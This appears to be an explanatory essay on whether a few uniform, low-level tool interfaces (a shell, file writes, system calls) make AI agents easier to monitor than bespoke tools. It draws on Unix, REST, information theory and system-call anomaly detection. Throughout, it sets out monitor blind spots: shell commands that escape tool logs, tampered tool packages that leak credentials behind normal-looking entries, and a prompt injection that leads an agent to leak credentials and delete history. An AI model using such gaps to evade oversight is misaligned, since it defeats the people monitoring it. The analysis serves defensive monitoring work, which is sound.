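# Whether Uniform, Low-Level Tool Interfaces Make AI Agents Easier to Monitor

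## What a tool interface is and what a monitor reads

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Companies use agents to write code and answer customers, often with nobody watching each step. One safeguard is a monitor, which reads the record of the agent's actions and looks for mistakes, misuse or sabotage. The monitor can be a person, a set of rules, a statistical detector or another language model.

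The tools an agent uses affect what a monitor can find in that record. A company can give its agent many special-purpose (bespoke) tools, such as `refund_order` and `delete_customer`, or a few general operations, such as reading a file, writing a file and running a command. The argument for a few general operations is that a small, fixed set of actions should be easier to log and to search for odd behaviour. The argument against them is that a reader can tell what happened from the name `refund_order` but not from `run`.

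### The agent loop and its trace

A language model only produces text. To act, it outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments. The application runs the operation and returns the result as new input. The model then outputs either another call or a final answer. This cycle is called the agent loop. The developer documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool* shows it as a short Python function that sends the conversation to the model, appends the reply, runs the calls in it, appends the results, and repeats. The function stops when a reply contains no calls or when it reaches a limit, which is ten rounds by default.

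A trace is the ordered record of tool calls and their results. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result, and for the definitions of the available tools. Developers decide how much of this to keep. For example, Anthropic's *Bash tool* lets a model request shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Its sample code logs each command before running it, so that a command that hangs still leaves an entry, and then logs only the first 200 characters of the output.

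The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools that other people have written. Under the specification in *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server answers a `tools/list` request with each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The agent's application then sends a `tools/call` request to use one. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its July 28 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

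A monitor can also record activity below the tools, at the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disks, memory and network. Programs use these by making requests to the kernel, known as system calls. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel. For example, `openat` opens a file, `write` sends bytes to it, `connect` opens a network connection and `execve` starts a program. Linux has several hundred system calls, and programs in every language use the same ones.

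"Low-level" can describe the interface the agent uses or the layer the monitor records, and most studies vary only one of them. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept three records of every agent session: the list of available tools, the transcript, and a system-call log that averaged about 3,500 events. Comparing these records can show what low-level recording adds when an agent has ordinary tools, but not what would happen if the agent had only low-level tools.

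### Four properties inside "uniform and low-level"

The phrase "uniform and low-level" combines four properties of an interface: how many operations it has, how abstract they are, how loosely their arguments are constrained, and whether every effect passes through them. A designer can change each property without changing the others much.

The number of operations in an interface does not determine how low-level they are. Linux has hundreds of system calls, which are about the lowest level at which activity is normally recorded. Anthropic's screen-control tool has 17 operations, including `left_click`, `scroll` and `type`, all of which describe hand movements. A shell tool has one operation, which covers everything from listing a directory to installing a new server.

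What a tool's arguments can contain matters at least as much as the number of tools. The tool in Anthropic's *Text editor tool* has four commands (`view`, `create`, `str_replace` and `insert`), each with a separate `path` argument, so a monitor can check a rule such as "no edits outside the project folder" against that field. The shell tool is just as uniform, but its `command` argument can hold any text. Anthropic publishes a sample check that admits only nine listed programs and rejects operators that join commands, and describes it as "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". The check misses an operator typed without spaces around it. It also admits `find`, which has an option for deleting files, so a `find` command that deletes the customer database would pass.

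A typed argument is not always a restricted one, either. In the Model Context Protocol specification, the example tools `get_weather` and `execute_sql` take a `location` and a `query`, both of type "string". A wrong location yields the wrong forecast, while a query can read or, given the permissions, erase a whole database. The schema alone does not distinguish these cases, so a monitor also has to know what each tool does with the string.

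A recording point provides what security engineers call complete mediation if every effect passes through it. Tool calls often fall short of this. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for watching agents from outside their own code, points out that a single shell command can escape a tool-level record by starting other programs whose actions the application does not observe. The system records at the kernel and the network instead, on the grounds that an agent cannot affect the world without going through one or the other. But the kernel covers only its own machine. If the customer records are in a cloud database, the local kernel handles a connection and some encrypted bytes, and the deletion happens on another machine.

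| Interface | Operations | What one operation describes | Arguments | Effects the record can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke tools | One per task | A business act | Named and typed | Whatever else the tool's code does |
| File-editing tool | 4 | A change to a file | A path, plus free text to write | What other programs do with the file |
| Shell tool | 1 | A command | Any text | Actions of the programs it starts |
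| Screen control | 17 | A click or keystroke | Coordinates and keys, plus free text to type | What the application does in response |
| System calls | Several hundred | A request to the kernel | Numbers, paths and raw bytes | Events on other machines |

The shell tool and the file-editing tool are both "uniform", but monitoring them involves quite different work. This matters because some developers now give their agents a shell and little else.

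### One deletion, six records

Suppose a small shop keeps its customers in a text file, one per line. Ana Ruiz appears twice, as number 2093 and number 4471, and a clerk asks an agent to remove the duplicate. The agent removes 4471. Here is how that act might look in the log under six different arrangements, in simplified notation:

```
Bespoke call    delete_customer(id=4471, duplicate_of=2093) -> deleted

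File write      write_file(path="/srv/crm/customers.csv",
                           content="id,name,email\n1001,...") -> ok

Shell command   bash("sed -i '/^4471,/d' /srv/crm/customers.csv")
                -> (no output)

Python block    python("rows = [r for r in rows if r['id'] != dup]
                        save(rows)") -> (no output)

System calls    openat("/srv/crm/customers.csv", read-only) = 3
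                openat("/srv/crm/sedK3x9Qa", create) = 4
                read(3, ...) = 3912 bytes
                write(4, ...) = 3877 bytes
                rename("/srv/crm/sedK3x9Qa", "/srv/crm/customers.csv")

Screen click    left_click(coordinate=[912, 344]) -> OK
```

The shop's owner could read the bespoke call without help. It includes the action, the customer and the agent's stated reason. It doesn't show what the tool's code does, such as whether it also erases Ana's past orders or keeps a backup. King and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which someone has tampered with a third-party tool package. The package reads a file of credentials and posts the contents to an attacker's server, and the user still gets the work they asked for. A tampered `delete_customer` would leave the same line in the log as the original.

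The file write gives the path and the complete new contents, but it doesn't show Ana's second entry, which was deleted. To find that entry, a reader has to compare the new contents with an earlier copy of the file. If the agent had used the `str_replace` command from Anthropic's editor, which takes the old text and the new text as separate arguments, the log would contain the deleted line next to an empty replacement. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, treats the choice between writing out a change and rewriting a whole file as cosmetic from a software engineer's point of view, since either converts into the other without loss. But the conversion requires the original file, which an auditor with only the log may not have.

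Anyone who knows `sed` can tell that the shell command deletes every line beginning with "4471,". The command doesn't include the customer's name, and there is no record of how many lines matched, because `sed` prints nothing here whether it deletes one line, five or none. The agent also happened to write the file's full path. A shell session keeps its working directory from one command to the next, so the agent could have moved to the folder ten commands earlier and then written only `customers.csv`. The command alone would then not identify the file.

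The Python block has the same weakness, but worse. It filters out some rows and saves the rest, but `dup` got its value elsewhere, perhaps in an earlier block or from a calculation that didn't print its result. In the second case, the trace never contains the number 4471.

The system calls here come from the `sed` command. They show which file changed and, with the usual timestamps and process numbers, when it changed and which program changed it. The only sign of the deletion is that the program read 3,912 bytes and wrote 3,877, a difference of 35 bytes, which is the length of Ana's line. Correcting a misspelt name would produce the same five calls with slightly different totals. Researchers call this distance between a low-level record and the meaning of the act the semantic gap. If the command had quietly copied the customer list to another folder or sent it over the network, extra calls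 would appear here regardless of what the tool-level log contained, but they would be mixed in with many others. In one staged attack, Zheng and colleagues captured 521 events, which their software merged into 37 before a language model analysed them.

The click gives a monitor the least information of the six. Its arguments are structured, but they are only two whole numbers, and a monitor can't tell what was clicked without a picture of the screen at the time. Anthropic advises developers that a short text such as "OK" is a sufficient result for a click, and the model can request several actions in a row before it asks for a new screenshot. If a company deletes the screenshots to save storage, its record of the clicks contains only coordinates.

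None of the six lines shows whether 4471 was the right record to delete. If Ana's current address was in 4471 and the stale entry was 2093, the log would look the same, except that the bespoke call would contain a false reason. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sketches a more serious case. An agent asked by a developer to summarise bug reports finds hidden instructions in one of them, leaks the developer's credentials and deletes the project's history. The logs contain only a sequence of ordinary-looking tool calls. To judge such a run, a monitor needs the original request and the results that came before each action.

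### Readable, auditable, detectable

"Easier to monitor" can mean at least three things, and the six records rank differently on each.

Readability is whether a reader can tell what the agent did. The bespoke call is the most readable and the click the least. Readability also depends on the reader. Most shop owners couldn't understand the `sed` command, but a programmer could, and so could a language model trained on a lot of code. The layout of the logging system matters too. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, MCP requests sent over the web have carried the tool's name in a header since the July 2026 version, so a gateway (a server that relays the requests) can route or block calls without opening the message. A gateway that reads only headers can tell `delete_customer` from `get_customer`, but it can't tell a deletion from a lookup if every call is named `bash`.

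Auditability is whether an investigator can reconstruct events afterwards and attribute them to the right agent, session and request. System calls are useful for reconstruction, but many programs on a busy machine make them at once, so someone has to identify which came from the agent. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, an isolated compartment of the machine, with its own recorder. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, they found none of the 8,240 recorded events in the wrong session's log. They leave out agents embedded in desktop applications and agents that were already running when recording began, both of which are fairly common. *AgentLoupe* (2026) goes further and labels kernel events to link each one to the exchange with the model that triggered it.

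Anomaly-detectability is whether abnormal behaviour stands out statistically. An anomaly detector flags actions that are rare or out of place without having to interpret them, so it needs events that it can count and compare. System calls and clicks are easy to count and compare. Shell commands are harder, because an agent can phrase the same action in dozens of ways. But a uniform set of events does not make the behaviour itself regular. As *AgentLoupe* notes, the same request to an agent expands into a different set of system actions on each run, so the range of normal behaviour is wide, and a harmful run can fall inside it.

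It is also unclear what a detector should compare. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes the unit of observation for agents as undefined: a single model call is too small, and examining a full run takes a lot of resources. A failure can also appear many steps after its cause, as when an outdated memory picked up at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18.

### Measuring detection

Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Take seven sessions, three harmful and four harmless:

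| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Harmless sessions | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the monitor flags two of the three harmful sessions and one of the four harmless ones. The true-positive rate, the share of harmful sessions flagged, is 2/3, or 67%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions flagged, is 1/4, or 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only one of the three harmful sessions. At 0.35, it catches all three and still raises one false alarm.

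Because both rates move with the threshold, researchers often report a single figure that does not depend on it, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the harmful case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Three harmful and four harmless sessions make twelve pairs. The harmful session scored 0.9 ranks above all four harmless ones, and those scored 0.7 and 0.4 each rank above three. The harmful session therefore ranks higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1. King and colleagues calculate AUROC over whole sessions.

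A monitor with a good AUROC can still be unusable when harmful cases are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags nine of the harmful sessions and about 100 of the harmless ones. Someone has to read all of these flagged sessions, though only about one in twelve is harmful.

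The number of false alarms also depends on the size of a "case". A false-positive rate of one in a thousand is excellent for a monitor that scores whole sessions. If the monitor scores single system calls and a session contains 3,500 of them, the same rate produces an average of three or four false alarms per harmless session.

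## Arguments from system design and information theory

Engineers settled on small, general sets of operations for operating systems and the web decades before there were AI agents to monitor. They did so mostly to make software easier to write and connect. Some of their reasons also apply to monitoring, and supporters of minimal agent interfaces now use them.

### Devices as files

*The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, July 1974) described an operating system then running at about 40 sites. A program opened a file by name and received a small number, the file descriptor, which it passed to `read` or `write`. The same calls worked on hardware because every device had an entry in the `/dev` directory. A program punched paper tape, for example, by writing to `/dev/ppt`. Disks, tape drives, communication lines and the computer's memory had entries too.

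Ritchie and Thompson give three reasons for this design. It makes input and output on files and devices as similar as possible, it lets a user hand a device name to any program that expects a file name, and it puts devices under the same protection as files. Unix marked each file with its owner and a few bits that determined who could read, write or execute it, and it controlled access to devices such as the tape punch in the same way.

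Shared protection is the reason that applies most directly to monitoring. A recorder attached to `open`, `read` and `write` covers every device that works through those calls, including devices added later. If each device had its own commands, someone would have to extend the recorder for each new device.

The resulting record has little meaning, though. Unix doesn't require files to have any particular structure and leaves that to the programs that use them, so editing a customer list and editing a lunch order are the same call with different bytes. The effect of a call also depends on the device. `seek` moves to a new position in a disk file but does nothing on a typewriter.

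`read` and `write` also turned out not to be enough, because some hardware needs operations that fit neither, such as changing the speed of a communication line. Later versions of Unix have a call for these, `ioctl`, which identifies each operation by a numeric code instead of a name. It takes a file descriptor, the code and some data, and the device's own software determines what the code means. On Linux, one code returns the size of a terminal window, and another tells a solid-state drive to discard part of its contents. To interpret an `ioctl` entry, a monitor needs a list of what the codes mean for each kind of device, and the uniform interface was supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

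### REST and visibility

*Representational State Transfer (REST)* (Fielding, 2000) makes a more direct argument about monitoring. It sets out design rules for the web, the most distinctive of which is a uniform interface between components. In practice, this means that programs use a few general methods, such as GET and DELETE, on resources that each have an address. Fielding argues that a general interface simplifies the system and makes interactions more visible, meaning that a third component, such as a firewall, can better monitor or control what passes between two others. However, a uniform interface is less efficient, because data travels in a standard form instead of one that suits the application.

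Fielding also attributes visibility to a separate rule, statelessness. Each request must contain everything needed to understand it, so a monitoring system doesn't have to look beyond that one request. Unix has a uniform interface that isn't stateless. Someone reading the log entry `write(4, ...)` can't tell what was written to without finding the `open` call that returned 4, and where the bytes go in the file depends on what the program has already read and written. A shell session has the same problem with its working directory and variables. The bespoke call `delete_customer(id=4471)` isn't part of a uniform set, but a monitor can understand it without reading earlier requests.

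REST's uniform interface also requires more structure than a shell does. Resources need identifiers, and messages have to be self-descriptive. A request such as `DELETE /customers/4471` specifies both the action and its target where any intermediary can find them. If the shop stores all its customer records in one file, individual records have no address, and a `write` identifies only the file. To get the benefit Fielding describes, the shop would have to give its agent general operations on separately addressed records.

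REST has an optional rule that lets servers send code, such as scripts, for the client to run. Fielding made it optional because downloaded code reduces visibility, even though it lets developers add features after release. An agent with a shell or a Python interpreter sends code in the other direction, to the machine that will run it, but anyone inspecting the message must still work out what the program will do before it runs. The REST argument therefore favors a small set of operations on well-identified resources over a single tool that accepts arbitrary code.

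### The reference monitor

Computer security provides another argument for a narrow interface. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's attempts to use data or devices. It has to run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed principles for protecting information, including complete mediation, which means checking every access, and economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible.

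Having only a few general operations makes those requirements easier to meet. If 50 tools each have their own checks, a developer can forget a check, and an auditor has to read 50 pieces of code. But a designer can get the same benefit with 50 tools by sending every call through one dispatcher, the part of the application that receives tool calls and runs them. The dispatcher can check and log each call, but not the actions of programs that a shell command starts.

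Saltzer and Schroeder's list also includes least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. This favours bespoke tools. An agent that can call only `refund_order` can't read the payroll unless that tool has a flaw, while an agent with a shell can do anything its user account allows. The shop can restrict the account, but operating-system permissions apply to files and programs, so they can't directly enforce a rule such as "may refund orders under $50".

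*Towards an Agent Operating System* applies the mediation argument to agents. It calls for a layer that intercepts and authorises every tool action, because the platform must "enforce what the agent's prompts can only request". It also argues that the existing kernel boundary isn't enough, because agents send emails, carry out financial transactions and delete production records, and no existing operating-system abstraction classifies an operation as reversible, compensable (possible to make up for afterwards) or irreversible. A kernel can refuse a network connection, but it has no field that distinguishes a balance enquiry from a payment, whereas a tool name like `send_payment` does distinguish them if the tool does what its name implies.

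Virtual machines are a clear example of the semantic gap. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, with its own operating system. A recorder placed beneath that operating system keeps working even if an intruder takes over everything inside the virtual machine, so its record is more complete and harder to tamper with. But it records disk blocks and network packets rather than files and users. Checking whether someone has changed a particular file requires knowing how the operating system arranges files on the disk. If the intruder alters the operating system, translating the record into files and users may become impossible.

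The gap doesn't matter for some purposes. A recorder can save a virtual machine's starting state, its outside inputs and their exact timing, then replay the whole run without interpreting any of it. But an investigator who wants to know why the password file changed still has to interpret the run during the replay.

### The argument for agents

Piskala (2026), in *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"*, extends the case for uniformity from Unix to AI agents. The essay connects the two through DevOps, a 2010s movement in which companies replaced manual settings in administrators' consoles with text files that they could review, test and keep under version control. Piskala argues that coding agents are now moving in the same direction, keeping plans and memories in files and writing code instead of calling a dedicated tool for each service. The essay quotes Jerry Liu, who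 reported in January 2026 that an agent with a file system and five to ten tools is at least as general as one with more than 100 MCP tools.

On auditing, Piskala argues that code is precise. A database query is unambiguous, unlike the instruction "find the relevant customer records," and a developer can test a script or preview an infrastructure change before applying it. Piskala also argues that work on files naturally leaves evidence, and recommends that every substantive action produce "a diff, a log entry, a commit" (a diff is a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a file, and a commit is a saved version with a note).

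The point about precision is based on comparing code with ordinary prose. It doesn't help in choosing between code and a typed tool call, because `delete_customer(id=4471)` is at least as precise as a query that deletes the same row.

Version control provides the evidence of file changes, and a company can use it with either kind of interface. A bespoke tool can commit each change it makes. An agent with a shell can change files outside the version-controlled folder, and reading a password or sending an email produces no diff. If the agent has permission to rewrite the project's history, it can also remove the evidence.

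Piskala lists five general operations, which are `list`, `read`, `write`, `search` and `execute`. A monitor can infer quite a lot about the first four from the operation and the path, but `execute`, like `ioctl`, is an exception. It can run any program, including one that performs the other four operations without separate log entries. Piskala mentions `ioctl` as an escape hatch that Unix sometimes needed, and accepts that a uniform abstraction hides complexity without removing it. The long life of Unix files is good evidence that programmers find them useful, but auditors have different needs. Piskala argues from history and reports no measurements, including any comparison of how many mistakes an auditor finds with each interface.

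Van Clief and McDermott (2026) propose a more specific design in *Interpretable Context Methodology*. They organise an agent's work into numbered folders, one for each stage, and each stage saves its output as plain text that a person can read and correct before the next stage begins. They point out that seeing these intermediate results in a conventional agent framework means adding logging or building a dashboard, whereas here a person can open the folder. The method is for sequential work with human review, and it gives up automatic retries and parallel agents. It makes the agent's products easy to inspect, but that doesn't do the same for its actions. If a research stage wrote a good summary and also emailed the customer list to a stranger, the output folder would contain only the summary.

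General file operations also leave out a tool call's declared purpose. The claim in `duplicate_of=2093` is useful to a monitor even if it is false, because the monitor can look up both records and compare them. If the agent makes the same deletion with a generic `write`, the monitor has no claim to check. A designer could add a `reason` field to `write`, but it would contain free text, which the monitor would have to interpret before checking.

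### Moving information from names to arguments

Information theory gives a way to calculate what happens when a designer merges many tools into one. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome, which is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. If an outcome x has probability P(x), then

H(X) = sum over all x of P(x) × log2(1/P(x))

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 because nobody learns anything from it. With n equally likely outcomes, the entropy is log2(n) bits.

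Each entry in an agent's trace has an operation name N and arguments A. The probability of the whole entry is the probability of the name times the probability of the arguments given that name. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, and averaging over all entries gives

H(N,A) = H(N) + H(A|N)

H(A|N) is the uncertainty that remains about the arguments once the reader knows the name. The formula holds for any interface, however many tools it has.

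Suppose the shop gives its agent 50 bespoke tools, which the agent uses equally often. The tool name in each call then carries log2(50) = 5.64 bits. Each tool takes one of 1,000 equally likely customer numbers, so the arguments carry log2(1,000) = 9.97 bits. If the shop replaces the 50 tools with a single shell tool, and the agent does the same things with exactly one command for each, the tool name is always `bash` and carries 0 bits. The command then carries all 15.61 bits, because it has to identify both the action and the customer.

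| Interface | Bits in the name | Bits in the arguments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bespoke tools | 5.64 | 9.97 | 15.61 |
| One shell tool, one command per act | 0 | 15.61 | 15.61 |
| One shell tool, four equally likely commands per act | 0 | 17.61 | 17.61 |

Merging 50 tools into one moves at most 5.64 bits per call from the tool names into the arguments. A monitor that can decode every command still has this information, but one that counts only tool names loses it. If the agent used one tool for 90% of its calls and divided the rest evenly among the other 49, merging would move only about 1.03 bits per call.

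The table's last row covers real shells, where the agent could delete a customer's line with `sed`, `grep`, `awk` or a short Python script. If it chooses among four such commands at random, the trace gains log2(4) = 2 bits per entry, although the shop's records change in the same way. A detector that learns from examples must then learn 200 kinds of act instead of 50. If the detector learns which act usually follows which, the number of possible pairs rises from 2,500 to 40,000, and many harmless pairs will be new to it.

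The calculation assumes that the shell command contains everything the bespoke call did, which is often false. The `duplicate_of` argument has up to 999 possible values, or 9.96 bits, and a command that simply deletes line 4471 omits that information. In this case, merging the tools destroys information that a monitor cannot recover from the command. The arithmetic so far gives no reason to expect a uniform set of tools to be easier to monitor, since at best it keeps the same information in a less convenient place.

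### Regularity and detector accuracy

Supporters of uniform interfaces can reply that regular data matters more to a detector than informative names. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* (Lee and Xiang, 2001) proposed entropy as a measure of that regularity. In the paper's simplest example, a user's log contains only the command `mail`, so its entropy is 0 and a single rule is enough to flag any other command.

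Order matters too, and conditional entropy takes it into account. It measures how uncertain the next event is when the reader knows the events before it:

H(next | previous) = average of log2(1/P(next | previous))

If a program alternates strictly between `read` and `write`, each call makes up half of the trace, so the entropy of a single event is 1 bit. But the previous event determines the next one, so the conditional entropy is 0, and two writes in a row would stand out. If the program instead chose each call by tossing a coin, the totals would be about the same, but the conditional entropy would be 1 bit and two writes in a row would not be unusual.

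Lee and Xiang measured conditional entropy in system calls from `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. They cut the traces into windows of 3 to 19 calls and calculated how uncertain the last call was, given the others. This uncertainty fell as the windows grew and was very small by six or seven calls. They then trained a rule-learning program to predict the last call. On normal traces, its error rate rose and fell with the conditional entropy. It made many more errors on traces of attacks, and with windows longer than six calls, the error rates for attacks and normal runs did not overlap.

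The fall in conditional entropy occurs partly because a long enough window appears only once in a finite log, so its last call looks perfectly predictable whatever the program does. The results on new traces are better evidence because the rules were tested on data the learner had not used. Eskin, Lee and Stolfo later let the window length vary within a trace and reported marked improvements in detection.

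Lee and Xiang also tested whether normal behaviour is easier to predict when the data include the object each system call used as well as the call's name. They took a week of `sendmail` audit records from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which named the file or other object used by each call. Many of these were temporary files, so full names would have made the data very irregular. Lee and Xiang therefore replaced each name with "system", "user" or "other", according to where the object was. Adding these labels slightly lowered both the conditional entropy and the prediction errors, but by their measure of accuracy relative to processing time, the gain was too small to justify the extra processing. The data contained no attacks on `sendmail`, so the experiment tested how well the detector predicted normal behaviour, not how many attacks it caught.

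This suggests that the arguments in an agent's trace help a simple detector when someone first sorts them into a few categories. Sorting is fairly easy with a `path` field and hard with a shell command. It also discards detail that may matter, since with only three labels, overwriting the customer list looks the same as overwriting any other file in the user's folder.

Lee and Xiang also found a benefit in separating different kinds of activity. The connection records from four days of simulated network traffic had entropies between 5.8 and 7.4 bits. Dividing the records by destination computer lowered the average to between 3.0 and 3.6 bits, and dividing them again by service lowered it to between 2.6 and 3.3. Detectors trained on the divided data made fewer errors on normal traffic. Bespoke tools provide a comparable division from the start, since a monitor can keep separate baselines for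 `refund_order` and `delete_customer`. If the agent uses a shell, the monitor first has to sort the commands by what they do.

Reg了ularity alone is not enough for detection, because harmful traces also have to differ from normal ones. With the merged shell tool, a log of tool names contains only `bash`. Its entropy is 0, so it is as regular as a log can be, but a harmful session produces the same log as a normal one.

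Relative entropy measures such a difference. For distributions Q and P, it is the average of log2(Q(x)/P(x)) over outcomes drawn from Q. Suppose deletions make up 1% of calls in normal sessions and 50% in harmful ones. A monitor that separates deletions from other calls then gains

0.5 × log2(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × log2(0.50/0.99) = 2.33 bits

of evidence per call, on average, that a harmful session is harmful. If the monitor reads only tool names and every call is `bash`, the figure is 0. If it can also decode the commands, it gets the 2.33 bits back. Relabelling the same events can never increase this quantity, so merging tools can't by itself give an ideal monitor more evidence. It can only make the evidence easier or harder for a less capable monitor to use.

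A fixed interface doesn't determine how accurate a detector will be. Maxion and Tan (2000), in *Benchmarking Anomaly-Based Detection Systems*, ran a detector on artificial sequences with different levels of conditional entropy. Lee and Xiang report that its performance changed with the regularity of the data, which suggests that results from one environment may not hold in another. Lee and Xiang found a similar pattern in real mail, where new traces of incoming messages differed more from the training data than those of outgoing messages did, and the detector made more errors on the incoming ones. Maxion and Tan (2002), in *Anomaly detection in embedded systems*, add that two detectors designed for the same phenomenon can perform differently on an unmistakably abnormal event. Predicting a detector's accuracy therefore requires knowing its blind spots as well as the regularity of the trace.

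These results also apply to agents only to a limited extent, because `sendmail` runs fixed code and its call sequences vary within narrow bounds. An agent's actions change from run to run, so researchers can't calculate the entropy of its traces from the list of tools and have to measure it from recorded runs.

The entropy derivation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way with either interface, which might not be true of a real agent. An agent may complete a refund in one call with `refund_order`, but with only a shell it might look for the database, read the table layout, write a script, get an error and try again. The extra steps could give a monitor more chances to notice something wrong, or they could make the one harmful command harder to spot among twenty ordinary ones. Researchers have to give the same agent the same tasks with both interfaces to find out which happens.

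## Laboratory experiments on system-call traces

Researchers have tested anomaly detectors on system-call traces since the mid-1990s, so these experiments are the oldest evidence on whether a small, uniform set of operations is easy to monitor. The experiments kept the system-call interface fixed and varied what the detector used from each trace: the calls' names, order, or arguments, or higher-level actions built from several calls.

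### Counting unseen sequences

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) used the immune system as the model for a detector that would learn what a program normally does and flag anything else, without a list of known attacks. They monitored programs that run with the administrator's rights, such as the mail program `sendmail`, because these can do the most damage and have a narrower range of behaviour than a human user.

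To build such a detector, a researcher runs the program normally and records the names of its system calls in order, then slides a window of k calls along this trace, one call at a time, and stores every distinct sequence. To check a new run, the detector slides the same window along the new trace and counts the sequences that are not in the store. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) used this version with k = 10. The 1996 version stored pairs of calls instead. For each call, it recorded which calls had come one place later, two places later and so on, up to the end of the window.

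Here is the whole-window version with k = 3 (`mmap` makes a file or a block of memory available to the program):

```
Normal trace    open read mmap mmap open read close

Stored          open read mmap
                read mmap mmap
                mmap mmap open
                mmap open read
                open read close

New trace       open read mmap open read close

Its windows     open read mmap     in the store
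                read mmap open     UNSEEN
                mmap open read     in the store
                open read close    in the store
```

The new run is the same as the normal one except that it makes one `mmap` call instead of two. One of its four windows does not appear in the normal run, a mismatch rate of 25%. The 1996 version would find one unseen pair among nine, because `open` never came two places after `read` in the normal run.

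The calculation doesn't include the name of the file that the program opened. If the program made the seven normal calls in the normal order but opened the shop's customer list instead of its own settings file, its mismatch rate would be 0. Forrest and colleagues deliberately left out arguments, such as file names, to find out how well the simplest assumption would work.

The researchers sent 112 test messages through `sendmail`, varying their length, content and destination, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. In the 1998 version, Hofmeyr and colleagues needed only 1,318 distinct sequences of ten calls to cover this activity, although the 53 different calls the program used could in theory form about 10^17 such sequences. Between 57% and 99% of the sequences from other programs, such as `ls` and `ping`, did not appear among those recorded from `sendmail`.

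Both teams then ran known attacks. The table gives the share of unseen pairs or windows in each attack trace:

| Attack | Program | Unseen pairs, windows of 11 (1996) | Unseen windows of 10 (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| syslog | `sendmail` | 1.7–5.3% | 17–30% |
| sunsendmailcp | `sendmail` | 5.2% | 25% |
| decode | `sendmail` | 0.3% | 1–2% |
| lprcp | `lpr` (printing) | 2.2% | 9% |
| Misconfigured server | `ftpd` (file transfer) | Not tested | 38% |

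The 1998 percentages are higher partly because a single unexpected call can produce ten previously unseen windows, while most of the pairs around it remain familiar. The differences between attacks are more informative. The syslog attack replaced part of the running mail program with the attacker's code, which made calls in an unfamiliar order. The decode attack misused a mail address meant for unpacking files, so `sendmail` did nearly its ordinary work and the trace was almost normal.

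A high mismatch rate doesn't identify an attack, either. Hofmeyr and colleagues also recorded a harmless fault in which two mail accounts forwarded messages to each other endlessly. Between 10% and 18% of its windows were unseen, more than in the successful printing attack.

Hofmeyr and colleagues suggest that their simple method may work because the data are so well structured, and that less structured data, such as user behaviour, may require a method that uses probabilities. An agent with a shell probably behaves more like a user than like `sendmail`.

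Even a single version of a program has no single normal pattern of system calls. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the same version of `lpr` at two universities and found that the sequences common to both made up only 40% of those recorded at one site and 29% at the other. A monitor would therefore need a separate baseline for each site. In live use, about one print job in a hundred still raised a false alarm.

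### The length of the window

Hofmeyr and colleagues found that they needed windows of at least six calls to detect every attack in their collection. Other researchers adopted the number without knowing why it worked. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, traced the number to what they call minimal foreign sequences in the attack data. A minimal foreign sequence never occurs in the normal traces, although every shorter sequence inside it does.

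The unseen window in the example above, `read mmap open`, is a minimal foreign sequence of length three, because the normal trace contains both `read mmap` and `mmap open`. With k = 2, all five windows of the new trace would be in the store, and the run would look normal.

Tan and Maxion tested this on artificial data. They generated streams of a million symbols, inserted one minimal foreign sequence of two to nine symbols into each, and tried window lengths from 2 to 15 symbols. The window-based detector found the inserted sequence whenever the window was at least as long as the sequence, and missed it otherwise. A second detector, which estimated the probability of each symbol from the symbols before it, found every inserted sequence at every window length because the sequences were made of pieces that were rare in the normal data.

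They then went back to the original recordings and found that one trace of the decode attack contained only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long: `fork`, `connect`, `close`, `close`, `connect`, `open`. Every other attack trace contained a shorter one. Without that trace, a shorter window would have been enough.

The necessary length therefore depends on the attack, and an operator can't calculate it from normal runs. According to Tan and Maxion, a window that is too long only wastes computing power. But in the printing data, Hofmeyr and colleagues found that the store filled up more slowly with longer windows, so a detector with a long window also needs more normal data before it stops flagging harmless runs.

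Tan and Maxion also examined Lee and Xiang's proposal to choose the window length from conditional entropy, which had fallen to almost zero at six or seven calls in the `sendmail` traces. They calculated conditional entropy for 100,000 random symbols drawn from an alphabet of 53. It also fell to zero, at a length of six, so a steep fall is weak evidence that a program behaves regularly.

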